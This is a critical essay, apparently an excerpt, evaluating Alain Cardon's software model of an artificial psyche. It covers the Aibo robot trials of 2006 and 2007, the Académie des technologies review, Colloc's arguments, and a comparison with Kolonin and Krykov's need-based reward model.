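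The article applies the model but does not test it, and its abstract mentions no trial, patient data or simulation. Marchais and Cardon use attractors and regulators to redescribe conditions that psychiatrists already recognise. They speak of a possible "reconciliation" between the clinical phenomena and the software concepts, and are careful not to claim that the two are identical. The redescription is quite natural for obsessions, where a thought keeps pulling a person back. But a framework that fits phobias, delusions and depression equally well may be too flexible for evidence from any patient to count against it.

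A test would need a prediction that could fail. For example, a programmer could weaken only one regulator in a running system and see whether the system became stuck on a single subject without also losing track of what was real. If weakening any regulator produced the same general confusion, the distinction between neurosis and psychosis would have no basis in the model.

The article also has a practical use for robot builders, because an attractor that becomes autonomous is a symptom in a patient but could be mistaken for success in a machine meant to develop its own wishes. The robot that waits at the door after losing interest in playing might have found a purpose or developed an obsession. Its designers would need a way to tell which before letting it modify its own tendencies, and counting how often it goes to the door would not be enough.

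### Cardon's warning

In 2016, Cardon and Itmi called their models "perfectly implementable today" and left it to the scientific community to decide whether to create such systems. They hoped people would use them in "very ethical fields". But scientists would be only one of the groups making the decision. Armed forces were an obvious customer, and Camus and El Kadhi had already written about the value of fast decisions to an army in urban war.

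Cardon describes the danger to ordinary users more directly in the introduction to his 2018 book. He points out that phones and tablets already make unrequested recommendations while refining the user's consumer profile. Computer systems with desires and needs, he writes, could go further and "inundate a human user" in procedures beyond the user's control. A machine would not need original goals to do this. If a manufacturer gave it a tendency to keep its owner's attention, that tendency could produce derived goals that neither the owner nor the manufacturer had foreseen.

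Cardon warns about this kind of system, but most of the book explains how to build one, and he does not conclude that research should stop. He says people must now ask the ethical question, including how they might justify "a decision not to build such systems".

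## What was built and how others judged it

An early program of this kind was controlling a robot dog ten years before Cardon and Itmi called their models perfectly implementable. The main record is an unsigned online log, mostly of trials with Sony's Aibo. It covers three trials in 2006, the last in *Experiment 3, Domain* (2006), and two in 2007. Cardon and Mickaël Camus very probably ran the trials, or at least took part in them, since "Alain" and "Mickael" were two of the people the robot recognised and the project's code name was "paloma", the same name as Camus and El Kadhi's simulator.

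### The Aibo trials of 2006

In the February trial, the robot could recognise six things: Alain, Mickael, a ball, a bone, a battery and the colour pink. The experimenters report a recognition rate of 90% but do not give the number of attempts. Sony's own Aibo software did the recognising, so the rate measures that software and is very little evidence about Cardon's agents. The software also gave the agents ready-made labels, so the experimenters did not have to solve the problem of getting from pixels to elements of meaning.

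The agents ran on an Apple laptop, not inside the robot. There were more than 1,000 of them, each with seven threads (strands of a program that run side by side). They drew on an 11-megabyte ontology, which is a catalogue of concepts, in this case verbs, people, objects, colours, emotions and physical abilities. Links between the concepts represented the robot's experience. The experimenters describe four phases:

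1. Data pass through the agents. Nobody watching can interpret the system's behaviour at this point.
2. The system interprets the data by forming a shape that depends on its goals.
3. It chooses a particular shape to direct its activity.
4. It uses that shape to make a plan of action.

The experimenters call the emerging group of concepts the "focal point", or the robot's "thought". In the first 14 seconds of their video, it contained "Ball", "Bone" and "Sympathy". The ball and the bone were in the scene, while "Sympathy" came from the stored links. The focal point then moved towards "Bone" and later took in "Front of". The experimenters interpret this as the robot's idea becoming more and more precise, and its movements with it.

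The trial is decent evidence that the program could turn a few recognised objects into a changing focus of attention, and that a small version didn't need the massively parallel machine Cardon had asked for in 2004. But without a comparison condition, the video can't show that the morphology was responsible. If somebody links "Ball" to "Sympathy" and activity spreads along the links, a ball will bring up "Sympathy" even without agents that track shapes. Running the same scene with the morphological agents switched off would have helped settle this. The trial has no bearing on consciousness, since "thought" is the experimenters' name for an active group of agents.

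The July trial was about emotion and included a rough comparison. The robot's goal was to play with the ball or the bone. The experimenters had linked "Pleasure" to seven concepts, including the ball, the bone and Alain, and "Dissatisfaction" to four: work, a generator, fatigue and also Alain. In a video without emotions, the robot wanted to play ball with Alain and succeeded. When emotions were included in another video, sorrow, joy and love all arose, and the robot forgot its aims and no longer wanted to play.

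One video for each condition is weak evidence, and the experimenters state that "all results are private". The robot "without emotions" still had pleasure, so they may have compared a few emotions with many. At best, the trial shows that the emotional process could change what the robot did. It doesn't support Camus and Cardon's argument that emotion helps a machine decide quickly, because emotion made the robot fail at its task. The failure doesn't refute the argument either, because the experimenters meant to show a mental state deteriorating, but they report no trial in which emotion helped.

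In October they connected two Aibos by wifi and tried to merge the robots' agent organisations at the level of the morphology, which they call "brain fusion". They say that one robot might direct the other, the two might form a joint morphology with a new focal point, or they might have nothing in common and stay separate. The entry has one video of the merging and another of the robots synchronising their goals, so the experimenters evidently ran the program. But they don't state which outcome occurred or give any measurements.

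Two robots can also agree on a goal by exchanging ordinary messages. To demonstrate fusion, the experimenters would have needed to find a joint focal point that neither robot produced alone, and to compare the pair with two robots that only exchanged messages. The videos are evidence of coordination at most, not of a shared consciousness.

### Camus's thesis and the trials of 2007

Camus completed a computer science thesis in 2007, *Système auto-adaptatif générique pour le contrôle de robots ou d'entités logicielles* (a generic self-adaptive system for controlling robots or software entities). Colloc cites it and three of Cardon's own texts when he writes that it is now possible to design autonomous systems with an artificial psyche. The thesis title describes something more modest, a general-purpose controller, which need not be a mind.

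The log's entries for late 2007 fit the thesis title, since they use the name "Auto-Adaptive System" and cover a piece of software as well as a robot. In November, the experimenters added part of HTML, the language of web pages, to the ontology, along with new agents and new "experience", and the program generated a simple web page. They take this to show that updating the ontology is enough to give the system new abilities. The system is flexible in that sense, but someone had to supply the new concepts and links, and the experimenters add that more complex pages would need more of the same work.

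The December trial, *Experiment 5, Domain* (2007), is subtitled "pathology". The robot's aim was to play with Alain. The experimenters changed the parameters of the word "Work" while the program ran, and the robot suddenly wanted to work. Their pictures show the morphology and the focal point before and after the change.

This is the clearest comparison in the log because the experimenters deliberately changed one thing and observed the result. It comes close to the test of Marchais and Cardon's theory in which a programmer weakens a single regulator, except that the experimenters altered a word and did not try the same change on other words. An operator could replace the robot's wish to play by editing one entry, which shows how far the robot was from having goals of its own. Its new goal came from the experimenters, but this doesn't prove that such a system could never have its own goals,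 since a drug can also change what a person wants.

### The Académie des technologies and the 2004 book

In 2012, the working group of the Académie des technologies wrote that Cardon's model had stayed "sur le papier" (on paper). This conflicts with the log of the Aibo trials. The group may not have known about the trials, or may have thought they covered too little of the design to count. The second view would be reasonable, because the trials implemented a thousand agents and a catalogue of linked words, while the 2004 book describes a proto-self, a self and artificial thought.

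The group still took the model seriously. After summarising 15 accounts of human consciousness, from Baars to Rosenfield, it looked for models that a programmer might implement, but found that few researchers had described theirs precisely enough. It chose to examine three, by Cardon, Gérard Sabah and Jacques Pitrat, a French AI researcher whose problem-solving program had been running for more than 20 years. The group called the scope of Cardon's book fascinating, its choice of themes courageous, and its "propositions concrètes et solides" (concrete and solid proposals) constructive, but found the book difficult in places and sometimes short of justification.

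The group's main criticism was that it did not always see why the simple parts from which Cardon builds his system were necessary, though it was generally convinced that they would be sufficient. An engineer building a flying machine needs only one design that flies, even if others would too. The criticism is more serious for Cardon's account of the human mind, because people might think in some other way that produces the same results. The group's confidence that the parts suffice also came from reading a book, and only a running system could confirm it.

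The group was not entirely detached, since its co-chair, Sabah, had communicated Cardon's 2006 article and had authored one of the three chosen models. The text represents only its authors' views, because the Académie debates such communications but does not vote on them.

The group then proposed to combine the three models. Cardon's would receive the sensor data and produce emotions and thoughts. Sabah's would manage attention and pass some problems to Pitrat's problem-solving rules. Basic needs, such as the need for energy, would supply lasting goals. The group saw no technological barrier to building the system, though it expected a great deal of work. It suggested that France or Europe spend tens of millions of euros over ten years on conscious machines. The proposal gives Cardon's model a demanding role but makes it only one part of the system, which is hard to reconcile with his ambition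 to describe a complete psychic system.

The group borrowed two lists of criteria to judge whether the combined model would be conscious. Igor Aleksander and Barry Dunmall require an agent to represent its surroundings, choose what to attend to, imagine things it does not perceive, use what it imagines to plan, and evaluate the plans using affective states. Majid Beshkar's list, for animals, consists of flexible reactions, recognising oneself in a mirror, communicating meaning, deception, memory of past episodes, and emotions. The group expected its model to meet seven of these 11 criteria fully and three partly. It wanted programmers to forbid the remaining one, deception.

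These forecasts rest on intuition, as the group admits, and the criteria are easy to satisfy in name. The Aibo program held concepts for the objects in front of the robot, and in July it had states called "Pleasure" and "Dissatisfaction" that affected the robot's behaviour. On a generous reading, a few linked words would meet two of Aleksander and Dunmall's five requirements. A useful test would have to specify the behaviour in advance. For example, the robot might have to find a ball behind a screen it had never seen before, which would require it to imagine the ball and act on that image.

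The group thought that complete validation would probably remain out of reach because nobody has an exact description of consciousness. In their view, other scientists could only compare the model's principles with their own intuitions. This seems right about experience, but it is too pessimistic about functions such as attention, memory and planning, which experiments can test. By Sabah's account, the combined model never reached the validation stage. Sabah (2022), in *Conscience et Intelligence artificielle(s) vues par Jacques Pitrat*, described the synthesis as "toute théorique" (entirely theoretical).

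### Colloc's objection about the missing past

Colloc (2020) is more optimistic about what engineers can do. In *Perspectives and Ethics of the Autonomous Artificial Thinking Systems*, he puts Cardon's system at level 9 on Jean-Louis Le Moigne's scale of information systems and concludes that people can now build such systems. A system at level 7 coordinates many decisions, one at level 8 imagines new ways of deciding, and one at level 9 judges its own decisions and sets its own goals. The rating describes the design's intended abilities. The Aibo program would fit better at level 7, because it needed an outside edit to make the robot want to work.

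Yet Colloc also objected that such a machine starts without a past, and he proposed internet access as a remedy. But development does more than fill a memory. Colloc himself mentions that kittens deprived of visual stimulation at birth do not develop normal visual pathways. Such a kitten could not make up for this by receiving information about what other cats had seen, because it would lack the means to use it.

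The Aibo program shows the same difficulty on a small scale. The experimenters say "Sympathy" appeared because the robot had previously felt sympathy for someone connected with a ball or a bone. But they could also edit the links that made up its experience in real time, through a stack of matrices. A link they entered would have the same effect on the focal point as one the robot had learned, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether it had the past they describe.

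A better remedy might be to let one robot develop slowly and then copy the result. The Académie des technologies group considers a similar case, robots given a module already trained at the factory, but it discusses them as a legal matter, because such modules are easier to test. The copies would start with structures shaped by experience, which internet access alone would not provide. But the first robot would still have to develop slowly, and its memories would concern its own body, so the method would work best for robots with the same build.

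### Whether organised activity would be felt

Even if a robot did develop in this way, with agents that formed, regulated and remembered stable representations, it might still feel nothing. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that we could fully explain how bats perceive by ultrasound and still not know what it is like to be a bat. Similarly, understanding Cardon's agents completely might not be enough to determine whether the robot feels anything.

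Colloc replies that Nagel's argument would abolish science, since nobody can live another person's life either, yet psychology studies people successfully. This overstates Nagel's claim. We can accept everything biologists have found out about bats and still think they have left something out. Colloc argues more convincingly that other people's experience is probably analogous to our own, but this inference relies on our having similar brains, bodies and histories. A robot made of software agents shares none of these with us, so the analogy is much weaker support for thinking that it has experience.

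He also borrows Pitrat's argument that planes fly very well without flying like birds, so machines might think without thinking like people. The argument is convincing for solving problems, where anyone can check the answer just as anyone can see a plane leave the ground, but nobody can check for feeling in the same way.

Cardon's answer, taken from Damasio, is that a thinking system needs a body it can feel. The Aibo experimenters also appeal to Damasio and describe body and mind as working together, but they kept the "artificial brain" on a separate computer for performance. They could have tested how much the body mattered by feeding the same program recorded sensor readings. If the focal point had developed identically, the body would have contributed only data.

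In this answer, feeling has a function. A robot that constantly registers its own condition can protect itself, change its plans and remember what damaged it, and feelings may well serve the same purposes in animals. The objection, however, is that the robot might do all of this without feeling anything. Cardon still has to assume that registering the body in the right way amounts to feeling it. Many philosophers accept something like this and many reject it, and no experiment with Aibo could have decided between them. Asking the robot wouldn't help much, because a programmer can easily make a robot report feelings.

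### Which parts a programmer could build

We can assess how much of the rest of the model is implementable without settling the question of feeling. The table shows whether each part has a data structure, a procedure, parameter values, running code and a measured result. It covers the 1998 and 2004 papers on agents, the later descriptions of the model and the Aibo log. A dash means that these sources contain nothing definite.

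| Part of the model | Data structure | Procedure | Parameters | Running code | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspectual agents | State vector | Four states; energy rules | Some | Yes | Population size only |
| Morphology | Histogram | Feedback from good and bad shapes | Range of 40 to 60 agents | Yes | Control helped in 85% of cases |
| Emotions | Linked words | Outline | – | Yes | Two videos |
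| Goals and intent | Graph of words | Outline | Adjustable, values not given | Yes | Before-and-after pictures |
| Organizational memory | Matrices of links | Manual editing | – | In part | – |
| Regulators and attractors | – | Defined by purpose | – | – | – |
| Organizational layer | – | – | – | – | – |

The upper rows look better than they should because the successes come from different programs. The 2004 experiment had a measured result, but its agents carried no meaning. The Aibo agents carried some meaning, as linked words, but have no published measurements. The most damaging gap is in the regulators, which Cardon relies on to turn elements of meaning into thoughts. The 2004 analysis agent regulated only the size of a population.

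*Computational Concept of the Psyche* (Kolonin and Krykov, 2026) has a similar aim to Cardon's work but does not cite him, so it is a separate attempt. It treats the psyche as the operating system of a living or artificial agent. It represents the agent's state as a list of numbers that includes its sensations, its actions and how unsatisfied each of its needs is. A second list, *x*, contains the long-term priority of each need and serves as the agent's personality.

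If *y*ₜ is the list of unsatisfied needs at time *t*, the agent's reward for a step is

*r*ₜ₊₁ = *x* · (*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₊₁),

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Kolonin and Krykov identify this reward with an emotional response. Take a hypothetical robot with priorities of 0.7 for play and 0.4 for energy. If a game lowers its need to play from 0.5 to 0.1 and raises its need for energy from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.24. The agent remembers which states followed which, how often, and how useful the change was. In the simplest version, it then picks the next state for which utility multiplied by probability is highest.

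A programmer could start work much sooner from Kolonin and Krykov's description than from Cardon's definition of emotion as a periodic disturbance of a representation, but their description still has gaps. They call the product of *x* and *y* both a "motivational vector" and a scalar product, but a scalar product is a single number, not a vector. They also describe a four-layer memory and a way to move knowledge between neural networks and symbolic logic, but their experiment tests only a minimal part of this design.

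In that experiment, an agent learned to play ping-pong against a wall. It had four needs: positive feedback for hitting the ball, avoiding negative feedback for missing it, novelty and predictability. When the agent gave equal priority to positive and negative feedback, it learned more slowly, and in some set-ups it never learned to play, because negative feedback discouraged it from exploring. When positive feedback had priority, it learned under every condition tested. Kolonin and Krykov varied the priorities and compared the outcomes, which the Aibo experimenters did not do systematically. But Kolonin and Krykov report the outcomes only in words, while the 2004 experiment by Campagne, Cardon and colleagues had 700 runs and a defined measure of error, which is better.

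The designers chose all of the ping-pong agent's needs. The first is named "Happy", which is no better evidence of feeling than Aibo's "Pleasure". Kolonin and Krykov published their code, so anyone who doubts the finding about punishment can rerun the program, but the Aibo experimenters kept their results private and mentioned patents on several of the methods.
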